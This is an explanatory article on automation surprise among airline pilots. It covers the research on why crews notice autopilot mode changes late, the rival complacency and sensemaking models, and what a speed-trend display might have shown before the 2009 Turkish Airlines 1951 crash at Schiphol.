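# Automation surprise and the case for watching trends in a system's key variables

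## What is automation surprise, and how often does it happen?

Automation surprise happens when an automated system acts, or fails to act, in a way its supervisor did not expect. Most research on it concerns airline pilots, who hand much of each flight to an autopilot and a flight computer, but it can happen wherever a person supervises an automated system.

In a mild case of automation surprise, the crew of an airliner has programmed its descent, but the aircraft stays level when it reaches the top of descent, the point where the flight computer calculated the descent should begin. The crew may not have dialled a lower altitude into the autopilot's control panel; on many airliners, the autopilot holds the cruise altitude until someone does. At 450 knots over the ground, the aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute, and an ordinary descent path loses about 300 feet per mile. A crew that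 notices after one minute is therefore roughly 2,250 feet above the intended path and has to descend more steeply for a while.

Woods and Sarter (1998) use this example in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, along with a similar one in which the aircraft flies through its target altitude without levelling off. In their studies of airline crews, pilots generally noticed the mismatch when the aircraft did something odd, rather than from the displays that showed what the automation was doing.

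### The basic terms

The pilots in the example are doing supervisory control, which means they set goals for an automated system, watch it and step in when needed, instead of controlling it by hand. What the system does with their goals depends on its mode, the setting that determines which goals it pursues and how it treats inputs. For example, an autopilot holds an altitude in one mode and follows a stored descent path in another. Pilots select modes, but the system also changes mode by itself, as when the autopilot switches from climbing to levelling off near the selected altitude. A mode change that doesn't immediately follow a command from the operator is called an indirect mode change.

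A state variable is a measurable quantity that describes the system's condition at a given moment, such as airspeed, the level in a tank, or the position of the trim (the adjustment that balances an aircraft nose-up or nose-down). Its trend is the direction and rate of its change over a stated period. For example, "180 knots, down ten in the last twenty seconds" gives both a value and a trend. The trajectory is the path that one or more state variables take over time, including their projected path. A threshold alarm gives less information than either, because it sounds when a variable crosses a fixed value, regardless of how fast the variable is changing. If the threshold is 130 knots, the alarm does not sound at 131, whether the speed is steady or falling fast.

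The argument about what supervisors should watch uses several other terms. Control effort is how much of its available action the automation is using to keep a variable where it should be. An autopilot may need a little aileron or nearly all of it to keep the wings level, and the wings look equally level in both cases. Observability, in human factors, is how easily a person can extract meaning from the data shown, as distinct from whether the data are present. Proactive monitoring means looking for departures from normal before an alarm, while reactive monitoring begins with the alarm. Trajectory monitoring, a convenient description rather than a settled term in the field, means comparing the path of chosen variables with the expected path or with a limit, to notice a departure before it matters.

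### Where the idea came from

People worried about automation surprise before it had that name. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The designer still leaves operators the tasks that were too hard to automate, and adds the new job of watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

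Bainbridge thought that job was hard for people to do well. Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may handle the plant like a beginner, and will have to take over just when something is wrong with it. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge also cited laboratory work on vigilance going back to 1950, according to which even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm system can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when it fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without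 noticing what they are.

In the same paper, Bainbridge pointed out that in batch processes, where variables have to follow a set trajectory, the person monitoring needs to know the correct trajectory, which takes special training or special displays. She also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, "so that trends do not become apparent until they are beyond control". She concluded that the automation should itself monitor unusual movement of variables. Her short discussion paper reasons from other people's studies and contains no new experiment. She explained why a supervisor might find out late, but had no figures on how often that happens.

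The vocabulary of automation surprise came from pilots. Wiener (1989) reported to NASA on a three-year study of crews flying the Boeing 757, then an advanced type, at two US airlines. The crews were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. His report is also usually cited for the questions pilots ask when the automation puzzles them. Woods and Sarter extended his list. Their version begins with "What is it doing now?" and ends with the complaint that changes can creep in unless you stare at the automation.

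Later researchers cite *Automation surprises*, a handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997), for the term "automation surprise". Definitions have shifted a little since. Woods and Sarter, following the chapter, use the term for situations in which the autoflight system surprises the crew by acting or failing to act. This definition doesn't require the crew to notice late, so their observation that surprises come late is an empirical finding. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) includes lateness in the definition, describing a surprise as the end result of a deviation between expectation and actual behaviour that the crew discovers only after noticing something strange. Every surprise is then late to some degree, so the claim that surprises are "usually noticed late" is partly true by definition. Woods and Sarter's broader definition is more useful for asking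 whether better displays could help crews discover the deviation sooner.

Surprise is easily confused with startle, mode error and complacency. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues distinguish startle, a bodily reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, from surprise, a mismatch between new information and expectations. Surprise can occur without startle when an event unfolds slowly. A mode error is an action that suits the mode the operator believes the system is in but not its actual mode. It can lead to surprise but is not itself a surprise. Complacency is insufficient checking of automation that has worked well so far. It already worried many of the pilots Wiener wrote about in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*.

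### How common it is

The best figures from routine flying come from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots by De Boer and Hurts (2017), *Automation surprise*. They estimated that a pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, which roughly means that the aircraft had a height, speed, position or attitude it should not have had. They estimated that each pilot has a reportable occurrence once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight control modes, and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

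De Boer and Dekker describe the same survey in more detail. It had 20 questions, and the team recruited pilots through the Dutch pilots' association, pilots' websites and in person at pre-flight briefings. The median respondent was 38 years old, had 7,500 flying hours and flew 28 flights a month. At that rate, three surprises a year is roughly one per hundred flights. For the central question, the team asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 of them described an event.

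Only one of those 180 events damaged the aircraft, so the rate of damage is very uncertain. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 7,000 to one in 33. The estimate for reportable events is firmer but depends on what counts as reportable. De Boer and Dekker give about one every three years per pilot, which is the rate you would get if pilots had three surprises a year and 10% of them involved an undesired state. The one-year end of de Boer and Hurts's range would require a broader definition of a reportable event.

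Of the 176 pilots who answered a question about who discovered the surprise, 89% said they had noticed it themselves, 7% credited an alerting system, 5% credited a fellow pilot, and none credited air traffic control. Alarms therefore revealed few of these surprises, which matters to anyone hoping to rely on them. The pilots weren't asked how early they noticed or whether they noticed by reading the displays. A survey of this kind also can't detect a mismatch that corrected itself before anyone noticed it.

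Respondents named a system malfunction as a cause in 63% of events. De Boer and Dekker suspect that most of these systems were working as designed and that the pilots had misunderstood them. This is a plausible guess, since they infer it from the high reliability of certified aircraft systems rather than from an investigation of the events.

It seems fair to read the figure of three a year as "a few times a year", since it could be too high or too low. De Boer and Dekker considered the sample representative of Dutch commercial pilots, but conceded that voluntary participation may have biased the prevalence. One online appeal for a survey on the subject, *Questionnaire 'human interaction on the flight deck'*, explained automation surprise to its readers and invited them to share their experience of it. Such an appeal probably draws pilots who have a surprise to report, which would push the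 figure up. Forgetting would push it down, because a pilot may not remember in December a surprise that lasted ten seconds in March.

The American evidence is larger and answers a different question. For the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a joint panel of regulators, industry and researchers collected events that involved the systems pilots use to manage the flight path:

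| Source | Number | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 734 | Voluntary US reports from 2001 to 2007, found by keyword and then reviewed in detail |
| Accidents | 26 | Worldwide, since a 1996 US government study, with a final report by July 2009 |
| Major incidents | 20 | Worldwide, formally investigated but below the definition of an accident, same period |
| Observed flights | 9,155 | Normal airline flights worldwide, with a trained observer on board |

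The panel coded each incident and accident report on a form with headings for the systems involved, problems of design, operation and training, threats and errors, and undesired aircraft states. The form's error categories include selecting the wrong mode and misprogramming the flight management system. These categories overlap with automation surprise but do not measure it. A wrong mode selection counts as an error whether or not it surprised anybody, and a surprise that followed a correct input may not appear under errors. The panel concluded that confusion about autoflight modes continued to occur, seventeen years after the warning in the 1996 study, and that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and hesitated to intervene.

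The panel warned more than once against reading its counts as rates. People choose whether to file incident reports, and the panel selected only the reports relevant to its task. The same warning applies to figures from the aviation website Avi-Go, which says in *Automation Surprise* that the 2013 study found surprise was a factor in 23% of the accidents and 45% of the incidents reviewed. These figures are secondhand, and even if they are accurate, they give the share of selected bad events that involved surprise. The chance that a given surprise ends badly is far smaller.

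There is much less evidence about automation surprise outside the cockpit. *Stressing Safety Assessment Methods by Higher Levels of Automation* (Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues) describes air traffic control as a field where automation still mostly supplies information and seldom proposes or carries out a solution. The paper treats surprise there as a risk that will grow with more automation. It explains that surprise using cockpit studies and gives no count of how often controllers experience it.

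### Why so many surprises and so few accidents

A rough calculation suggests that automation surprises far outnumber accidents. If 100,000 airline pilots each have three surprises a year, and the two pilots in a cockpit always share them, there are 150,000 surprises a year. The working group's list has 26 accidents over about thirteen years, or two a year. Even if surprise contributed to all of them, there would be about 75,000 surprises for each accident. The inputs are crude, because the calculation applies a Dutch rate to the whole world and the list includes only selected accidents. But even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, there would still be thousands of surprises for each accident.

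Woods and Sarter explain the gap partly by the skill of the people involved. Pilots and airlines know that the automation can surprise them, and they work around it with policies, personal tricks and bans on certain features. One training manager said, "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off." Most mismatches therefore end in a correction, as the late descent did.

The rest of their explanation is that a surprise does serious harm only when other problems accompany it. The problems they list include fatigue, poor coordination between the pilots, a situation unlike anything in training, a late or rough handover from the automation to the crew, and small slips that add up. If four such problems each occurred independently on one flight in 20, all four would coincide on one flight in 160,000. In practice they coincide more often than that, though still rarely, because they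 are not independent. Tired crews coordinate worse, and trouble of any kind adds to the work of dealing with the automation when the crew has the least attention to spare.

Landman and colleagues put 20 airline pilots through the same aerodynamic stall twice in a simulator, once announced and once disguised as part of a different exercise. The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall was unexpected. This was not an automation surprise in the strict sense, because the experimenters caused the stall with a sudden tailwind and a hidden trim change. They had also drawn the pilots' eyes away from the instruments just beforehand, so distraction may explain some of the effect. However, the pilots had practised stall recoveries in the same session, which a surprised crew on an ordinary flight won't have done.

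Woods and Sarter call the rare bad outcome a "going sour" accident, in which the crew and the automation together turn a minor, recoverable event into a hazard step by step. Their evidence comes from simulator studies, incident reports, interviews and a small number of accidents, and they left open whether such accidents were becoming more common. The 2013 panel cautioned that the relationship between incidents and accidents is complex, and that a measure that reduces one risk can create another. So halving the number of harmless surprises would not necessarily halve the number of accidents.

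The time a crew has to recover probably matters more than the number of surprises. A crew that flies past its top of descent has many minutes to notice and correct the error. An aircraft on final approach at 1,000 feet, descending at a typical 700 feet a minute, will be on the ground in under a minute and a half. Woods and Sarter worried that a crew that learns of the mismatch only from the aircraft's behaviour may have too little time left to recover.

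## Why does automation surprise its supervisors, and why do they notice late?

How long a crew has to recover depends partly on when it discovers the mismatch. Woods and Sarter blamed late discovery on poor coordination between pilots and automation, and argued that automation surprise is most likely when three conditions meet:

1. The system acts without an immediately preceding command from its operator.
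2. The operator's understanding of how the system works in different situations has gaps.
3. The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

Any one of these conditions alone usually does little harm. A central heating system switches itself on without a command, but nobody is surprised, because people know roughly what a thermostat does and can feel the radiators warm up. When all three conditions hold, the system does something new, the operator has no reason to expect it, and nothing prominent on the displays corrects the operator's belief.

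Somebody who presses a button usually looks to see whether it worked, but nothing prompts them to check when automation acts without a command, so the change is easy to miss. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, an article by Sarter and Woods, describes the extra knowledge and attention that the flexibility of modes requires. Each mode gives pilots another way to do the job, but they have to know when to use it and keep track of whether it is active. Training doesn't fully prepare them for this. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and that pilots "learn the rest of the system on the line".

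*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* also traces mode problems to operators misidentifying the current mode, not understanding what it is doing, and failing to predict what it will do. These are mostly what you'd expect from Woods and Sarter's second and third conditions. Under their first condition, the mode and its behavior can also change while the operator is attending to something else.

### One mode change, from trigger to surprise

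On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot can tell the autopilot to climb or descend at a fixed vertical speed. If that rate is too steep, the airspeed leaves its target range, and the system switches by itself to a mode called Level Change. This protects the airspeed, but the aircraft may then climb or descend at a very different rate. In a survey reported in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), pilots mentioned this switch more often than any other uncommanded mode change.

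Suppose that a crew at 24,000 feet selects a climb of 2,000 feet per minute, which is more than the engines can sustain at a constant airspeed. The numbers are invented, but the sequence follows the pilots' descriptions:

| Minutes | Height the crew expects (ft) | Actual height (ft) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24,000 | 24,000 | The crew selects the climb rate, and the airspeed starts to fall |
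| 1 | 26,000 | 26,000 | The airspeed reaches its lower limit, the mode changes, and the climb slows to 800 feet per minute |
| 2 | 28,000 | 26,800 | The crew is busy with something else |
| 3 | 30,000 | 27,600 | The crew expects to reach 30,000 feet and finds the aircraft 2,400 feet lower |

The system stops doing what the crew expects at minute one, but the crew doesn't notice until minute three. This is an indirect mode change, because the pilots gave their command a minute before the change and asked for something else. A pilot who doesn't know that the system leaves vertical speed mode to protect the airspeed has no reason to look for the change. The only direct sign of it is a different abbreviation on a cockpit display, but the airspeed had been falling for a minute before the mode changed.

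The delay can be much longer when the surprise starts with an incorrect or missing input. One pilot in the survey described a crew that planned to cruise at 31,000 feet until air traffic control told it to level off at 29,000. The crew did so but left the old cruising altitude in the flight computer. Nothing looked wrong until the aircraft reached the top of descent and stayed level. By the time the pilots worked out why, their airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. They started the descent, and the flight computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain its path. The steep descent set off an air traffic control alert and brought the aircraft to its maximum speed.

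In that case, the crew's understanding stopped matching the computer's settings when the aircraft levelled off at 29,000 feet, perhaps hours before the descent. The crew couldn't have detected the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour during the cruise, because the aircraft flew just as it would have with the correct entry.

Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover mismatches from what the aircraft does and not from the displays. A crew that relies on the aircraft's behaviour can't discover a mismatch until that behaviour changes, however alert the crew is, so late discovery is not just due to slow or inattentive pilots.

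### Why the displays don't reveal the mismatch

The information that would have prevented the missed descent was in the cockpit throughout the cruise. The altimeter showed 29,000 feet, and the flight computer had 31,000 entered. To notice the problem, a pilot would have had to open the right page on the computer's small screen, compare the two numbers and remember that the difference would affect the descent.

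In Woods and Sarter's terms, the data were available but their observability was low. Observability depends on the person and the situation as well as the display. They propose a demanding test, which is whether the displays help people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. A page fails this test if a pilot opens it only when he already suspects a wrong entry.

The distinction also explains why these events look baffling afterwards. An investigator who knows what went wrong also knows which number mattered, and may wonder how the crew missed it. The crew had to pick that number out from everything else in the cockpit without knowing that anything was wrong.

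Woods and Sarter single out the flight mode annunciations, the short text labels on the main flight display that name the active modes, for their very low observability. Each label shows the current setting but not why the mode changed, how the aircraft's path will differ as a result, or what the system will do next. Pilots have to supply all of that from memory, so the labels are least useful to those whose understanding has gaps. Pilots also have to notice a label before it can help them. Woods and Sarter thought that telling pilots to look harder at the labels or call out each change was generally ineffective, and that minor adjustments to the labels wouldn't help much either.

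Pilots also have to combine the mode labels with other information. On the 737-300, according to Sarter and Woods, this includes the map of the programmed route and the target values on the autopilot's control panel. Some other targets appear only on particular pages of the flight computer. One target can also override another, as when the altitude on the control panel prevents a programmed descent.

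This work tends to increase when pilots are already busy, because mode changes are most common during climb and descent. Woods and Sarter call the general pattern the escalation principle, meaning that people have to handle more information to cope with a process when it has more trouble or moves faster. An interface that takes some effort to interpret may be tolerable in cruise but unmanageable during a rushed approach.

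The moving map is an example of a better cockpit display. It draws the aircraft's position on the programmed route, so a pilot can quickly see whether the route turns the wrong way at the next waypoint. The aircraft in these studies had no equally good picture of the vertical path, and problems with vertical navigation were the largest group in the 1993 survey. The lack of such a picture may not fully explain this, because vertical navigation is also harder to understand and to draw. Woods and Sarter thought the solution would probably have to include a vertical display, but acknowledged that it would be much harder to design than the map.

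### The studies behind the account

Sarter and Woods surveyed 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, asking them to describe times when the flight management system had surprised them and any modes or features they didn't understand. The 135 who replied had an average of 944 hours on the type. Thirty-eight reports concerned the logic and calculations of vertical navigation. In 25 of those, pilots couldn't picture the path the computer would follow, and in nine, the aircraft had failed to start down at the top of descent. Another 28 reports concerned uncommanded mode changes. Data entry accounted for 54, largely because three versions of the software were in use and required different formats for the same entry. Many of those 54 are better described as ordinary frustration with a computer than as automation surprise.

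The survey had a response rate of 15%, so it can't show how common these problems were. Sarter and Woods used it to identify different kinds of difficulty, then checked whether the same kinds appeared among ten crews they observed in 15 training sessions on a 737-300 simulator. The sessions covered six scenarios, each a complete flight allotted about three hours, and the instructor sometimes paused the simulation to ask questions. The pilots were experienced but new to this aircraft.

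The crews picked up the standard procedures quickly. In the last three sessions of the course, their errors and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system worked together. For instance, some lost track of the automatic switch to holding altitude after a level-off, and of the need to reselect a climb mode to resume climbing. Some could describe what the automatic throttles did during a normal take-off but struggled to apply that knowledge to an aborted one. The line pilots had reported the same kinds of problem, which suggests that these weren't just beginners' mistakes.

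Sarter and Woods then tested 20 experienced pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco that lasted about an hour. They designed the scenario to bring up the problems they had already collected. For example, after air traffic control sent the aircraft off its route, the pilots had to get the autopilot to rejoin it, which works only under certain conditions. An observer recorded what the pilots did and asked them questions during quiet periods. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but the experiment exposed various gaps that could affect their performance when something abnormal happened and time was short.

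*Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) tested whether newer designs solved the problem, using a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A-320, then one of the most advanced automated airliners. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots might intervene late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought this might be because the A-320's automation acted more independently and its parts were more tightly linked.

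These studies are good evidence that experienced pilots misunderstand the automation in specific, recurring ways. The evidence that pilots generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour is less precise, since Woods and Sarter say this happens "in most cases" but don't give a count. The survey is also a poor guide here, because a pilot who spots a wrong mode on the display and corrects it within seconds probably won't remember it as a surprise. Displays may therefore prevent more surprises than the reports suggest. Simulator observations are less prone to this bias, since an observer can record a correction the pilot would soon forget.

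### Whose failure is a surprise?

Researchers also disagree about what kind of failure an automation surprise is. Some treat it mainly as a lapse in an individual's attention, as the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey did in a model they proposed in 2010. In it, an operator who has long seen the automation work well trusts it too much, checks it less, and so loses an accurate picture of the situation. The longer nothing contradicts that trust, the greater the potential for complacency. The model is normative because it compares the operator's attention with some standard of how a person should have allocated it.

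The other view treats surprise as part of sensemaking, in which people continuously fit what they see to what they expect. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, call a person's current understanding a "frame". A frame explains what the person has already seen and determines what they look for next. When something doesn't fit the frame, the person is surprised, and may then explain it away, adjust the frame or search for a new one. Rankin and colleagues object to the common diagnosis "loss of situation awareness" because it suggests that the pilot was at fault for not paying attention, and ignores how his expectations directed his attention.

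The researchers interviewed 20 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 10,900 flying hours, and collected 48 cases of surprise. In one, the crew of a 737 forgot to switch on the second autopilot during an approach. This became a problem only when they had to abandon the landing, because on that aircraft a single autopilot disconnects in a go-around. The nose rose anyway, because the autopilot had already trimmed the aircraft nose-up during the approach, so the crew believed the autopilot was flying when nobody was. The aircraft's behaviour fitted this mistaken belief for a while, so a crew that waits for the aircraft to do something odd can sometimes wait too long.

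In another case, a first officer saw a 600 kg difference in fuel between the left and right tanks and concluded that there was a leak. When the captain came back from the toilet, he agreed. They worked through the leak checklist, looking in the fuel quantities for evidence that supported their diagnosis, and shut down a healthy engine. The actual fault was a damaged valve. One tank was low, but the other still held as much as before take-off, which a leak wouldn't explain.

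The most common difficulty in the interviews was too much information or conflicting information. One captain received a warning that his airspeed sensors disagreed, although all the indicators showed the same airspeed. Further warnings followed, and the aircraft began to climb when it should have been descending. He spent three or four minutes trying to understand the problem, then gave up and flew by hand. Rankin and colleagues count this as a distinct response, in which the pilot stops looking for an explanation and returns to something he knows how to do.

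The interviews show how pilots experience surprise, which accident data rarely do. They can't show how often each difficulty occurs, and Rankin and colleagues didn't try to derive figures from them. The pilots were volunteers describing past events, and 14 of the 20 were instructors or examiners, so they may have been better than most pilots at explaining what had happened.

### Testing the two models

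De Boer and Dekker used their survey of Dutch pilots to compare Parasuraman and Manzey's model with the one proposed by Rankin and colleagues. They derived contrasting predictions from the two models and checked them against what pilots said about their most recent surprise:

| Question | Prediction from the complacency model | Prediction from the sensemaking model | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
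| Does trust in the automation fall afterwards? | It may fall considerably after one bad experience | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a large fall |
| Who or what reveals the mismatch? | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | 89% said they noticed it themselves |
| What was the cause? | Too much trust, or lost awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation in that context | 63% named a malfunction, 24% a wrong input and 19% poor knowledge of the systems |

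De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sensemaking model fitted better on all three points. The answers lean that way, but less strongly than the table suggests.

The pilots' answers about trust are only weak evidence against the complacency model, which says that one bad experience may reduce trust considerably, not that it must, and 41% of the pilots did report some reduction. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that researchers haven't established a strong link between how much people say they trust automation and how often they check it, so a pilot could report unchanged trust and still have been checking too little.

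The result on discovery may partly reflect the survey's wording, because asking pilots about the last time they exclaimed in surprise favours events they noticed themselves. Pilots may also prefer to remember having caught the problem, though De Boer and Dekker consider this slightly far-fetched.

The evidence on causes is the weakest. De Boer and Dekker report that pilots blamed excessive trust or complacency in 38 cases (12%) and loss of awareness in 25 (8%). These are percentages of the 315 reasons pilots gave, whereas the 63% for malfunctions is a percentage of the 180 events. As shares of events, excessive trust comes to 21% and loss of awareness to 14%. If the 19% for poor knowledge is also a share of events, as it seems to be, pilots blamed excessive trust slightly more often than poor knowledge. These figures then favor the sensemaking model only if most of the reported malfunctions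 were really misunderstandings, as de Boer and Dekker suspect. When they asked about surprises in general, poor knowledge scored higher than excessive trust, but only by 3.1 to 2.9 on a six-point scale.

The statistical tests on trust and discovery also don't favour one model over the other. They show that pilots didn't choose randomly among the options, but neither model predicts that they would.

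The survey is modest evidence against the idea that surprise is mostly due to complacency. A survey probably can't do much more, because pilots who stopped checking the automation may not know that they did. Recording where pilots look before a surprise would help, but it might not settle the question. Pilots sometimes look straight at a label without taking it in, and de Boer and Dekker accept that this is consistent with both models.

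### What each model implies for a remedy

If complacency is the main problem, the remedy is to change the operator. Parasuraman and Manzey wanted to make users less prone to complacency and to letting an automated aid replace their own checks. Training is the obvious way to do that. An airline that accepted their model might include occasional automation faults in simulator sessions, so pilots don't come to assume the system is always right.

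The sensemaking model also supports a different kind of training. Rankin and colleagues recommend practising with ambiguous and conflicting information, because pilots who handle a familiar failure well in a routine exercise may not recognise it when it appears in another context. De Boer and Dekker add that if further research confirms that pilots misunderstand the system, it may be worth redesigning the automation to make it easier to understand correctly. Woods and Sarter likewise wanted simpler mode changes and better feedback about what the automation will do next.

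The models overlap more than the dispute suggests. Woods and Sarter's own list includes gaps in an individual's knowledge as well as properties of the machine. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, complacency grows as long as nothing contradicts the operator's trust, so a display that reveals a mismatch sooner should help whichever model is right. The display would have to work without the operator first suspecting a problem.

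Some of the pilots Rankin and colleagues interviewed spoke of "staying ahead of the aircraft", which one description explained as monitoring the aircraft to predict the outcome of trends. They tried to do this to prevent surprises, and to stay alert when there was little else to do. Rankin and colleagues didn't test whether it worked, but they pointed out that reliable automation may make the skill harder to learn, because pilots who rarely see the aircraft depart from normal get little practice in recognising the early signs.

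## What would trends have shown in two airliner accidents?

The advice to stay ahead of the aircraft is hard to test because most flights, unlike many accidents, leave no public record of what each instrument showed. Investigators have reconstructed two Boeing 737 accidents almost second by second, which is enough detail to work out which variables were changing, how fast, and how long before the crew reacted.

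### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board asked Sidney Dekker, who later co-wrote the survey of Dutch pilots, for a separate study of the crew. Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) treats the accident as an unusual automation surprise.

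The fault was in the left of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a reflected radio signal. During the approach, it read minus 8 feet. The altimeter didn't register a fault, so the captain's display showed the number in its normal colour with no warning flag. The first officer's display showed the correct height from the right altimeter. The crew knew something was odd. The captain said "radio altimeter" after a landing gear horn sounded needlessly at about 8,000 feet. A third pilot, aboard because the first officer was still in training, mentioned a radio altimeter failure during the final approach.

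The crew had reason to think the left altimeter's wrong reading didn't matter. The first officer was flying with the right autopilot, and according to Boeing's manual, each of the two flight control computers had its own independent radio altimeter. According to the training software, the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, took its commands from the flight control computer. From these statements, a pilot would conclude that only the right altimeter mattered on this approach. But the autothrottle used the left one whichever autopilot was on, and Dekker found no mention of this in the material given to 737 pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) adds that the autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter if the left one had detected its own error. The Board agreed that the crew could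 not have known what the wrong reading would do.

Air traffic control had turned the aircraft in close to the runway and kept it at 2,000 feet. This left it above the glide path, the radio beam that aircraft follow down to the runway, so the crew had to descend and slow down at the same time. A 737 can do both only with its engines at idle. At 09:24:13 UTC, the crew selected a rate of descent. One second later the autothrottle, using a height reading of about minus 8 feet, changed to the mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown.

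The mode label on the display read "RETARD", which appears both when the autothrottle idles the engines for landing and when it idles them for an ordinary descent. In an ordinary descent, according to the manual, the next mode protects the aircraft from flying too slowly. The landing mode has no such protection. It keeps the thrust levers at idle and pulls them back if a pilot pushes them forward and lets go. For more than a minute, the crew had the idle thrust they wanted, and the label was consistent with it. They may not have read the label. Dekker cites an eye-tracking study of 12 flights in which pilots never looked at the label for about two in five mode changes.

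The times, heights and speeds below are mostly Dekker's. The last height and the 750 feet come from the Safety Board.

| Time (UTC) | Height (ft) | Airspeed (knots) | Selected speed (knots) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:24:14 | 2,000 | 160 to 170 | 160 | The autothrottle changes mode and "RETARD" appears |
| 09:24:46 | 1,330 | 169 | 160 | The aircraft reaches the glide path |
| 09:25:04 | 1,000 | 160 | 160 | The captain calls out the height |
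| About 09:25:20 | 750 | 144 | 144 | The crew starts the landing checklist, and the speed falls through the selected value |
| Shortly before 09:25:48 | 500 | 110 | 144 | The third pilot has just told the cabin crew to sit down |
| 09:25:48 | 460 | 100 to 110 | 144 | The control columns vibrate to warn of a stall |

The crew first visibly reacted to the vibration, which comes from a device called the stick shaker. Somebody pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle was still engaged and pulled them back. According to the Safety Board, the levers didn't reach full thrust until nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled, and the remaining height of about 350 feet was too little to recover.

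### What the speed trend could have told the crew

Airspeed, the outcome itself, was the variable that moved. The flight path looked fine because the autopilot kept the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose, using more and more control effort as the speed fell.

By these figures, the aircraft lost about one knot a second between passing 1,000 feet and reaching the selected speed of 144 knots, and slightly more than that afterwards, so the trend hardly changed when it became dangerous. A pilot who glanced at the speed at 09:25:10 and again at 09:25:30 would have seen it falling both times, but only the first fall was wanted. Dekker argues that the crew had to notice that the speed did not stop falling and that the mode did not change. Research he cites suggests that such non-events are very hard for people and machines to detect.

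The timing of the crew's selections made this harder. At 1,000 feet the speed matched the selected 160 knots, so a working autothrottle would normally have started adding thrust at about that point. Within roughly ten seconds the crew extended the flaps fully and selected 144 knots, so the continued slowing looked right again.

Here, a useful trend display would have to show both where the speed was heading and where it should level off. Suppose an arrow marks the speed expected ten seconds ahead. With a working autothrottle, the arrow would shrink as the speed neared 144 knots. On flight 1951, it would still have pointed at least ten knots lower when the aircraft reached 144 knots, almost half a minute before the stick shaker. The frame around the speed readout changed colour and flashed only at 126 knots, 11 to 15 seconds later at the rate the speed was falling. A pilot who understood the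 arrow could have had about twice as long to act as one who waited for the flashing frame.

Some 737s also have an amber light based on a similar comparison of the speed with its target. According to the manual, it flashes when the autothrottle's speed error is too large, for instance when the speed is 5 knots below the selected value and not approaching it. On this flight, that condition would have held once the speed fell to 139 knots, three or four seconds after it fell below 144. Dekker didn't know whether this aircraft had the light, or whether anyone would have seen it.

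### The display already had a speed trend

The 737-800's main flight display has this arrow. The Safety Board's diagram of the display labels it a "speed trend vector", and Dekker discusses it in his account of how the display presents speed. The diagram shows the general layout, not a reading from the accident flight. But if the display was working normally, both pilots had a speed trend in front of them throughout the approach. They didn't act on it, or on the speed readout, the flashing frame or the rising nose on the artificial horizon.

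The 737-800's airspeed display already included a trend arrow, which weakens the case for preventing such accidents by adding a trend. But the display may have presented the trend badly. It shows airspeed on a vertical tape, where the scale slides past a fixed pointer. Dekker argues that on an older round dial, pilots learn to recognise at a glance whether the pointer is in the right part of the dial, and its movement shows the trend. He describes the arrow on the tape as an attempt to restore what the dial provided naturally, and cites research from 1968 that found changes harder to notice on a tape.

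Dekker accepts that the tape alone can't explain the accident, and one of his examples supports this. In 1984 a DC-10 landed at New York's Kennedy airport after its autothrottle had failed to slow it down. It crossed the runway threshold 50 knots too fast, touched down more than halfway along the runway and ended up in the water beyond it. The crew had relied on the automation even though they had round dials, which Dekker considers better than the tape.

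It seems more likely that nobody on flight 1951 was looking at the speed. The crew spent almost all of the last 30 seconds before the stick shaker on the landing checklist, which required them to look at the speedbrake lever, the landing gear lights, the flap indicator and the switches above the windshield. Turkish Airlines printed this checklist on an A4 card. Dekker sat in a 737 and found that one of the most plausible places for the captain to hold the card was between himself and the control column, where it hides the speed display. Nobody knows where the captain held it, and the first officer's view was probably clear. The runway lights may also have come into sight at about this time.

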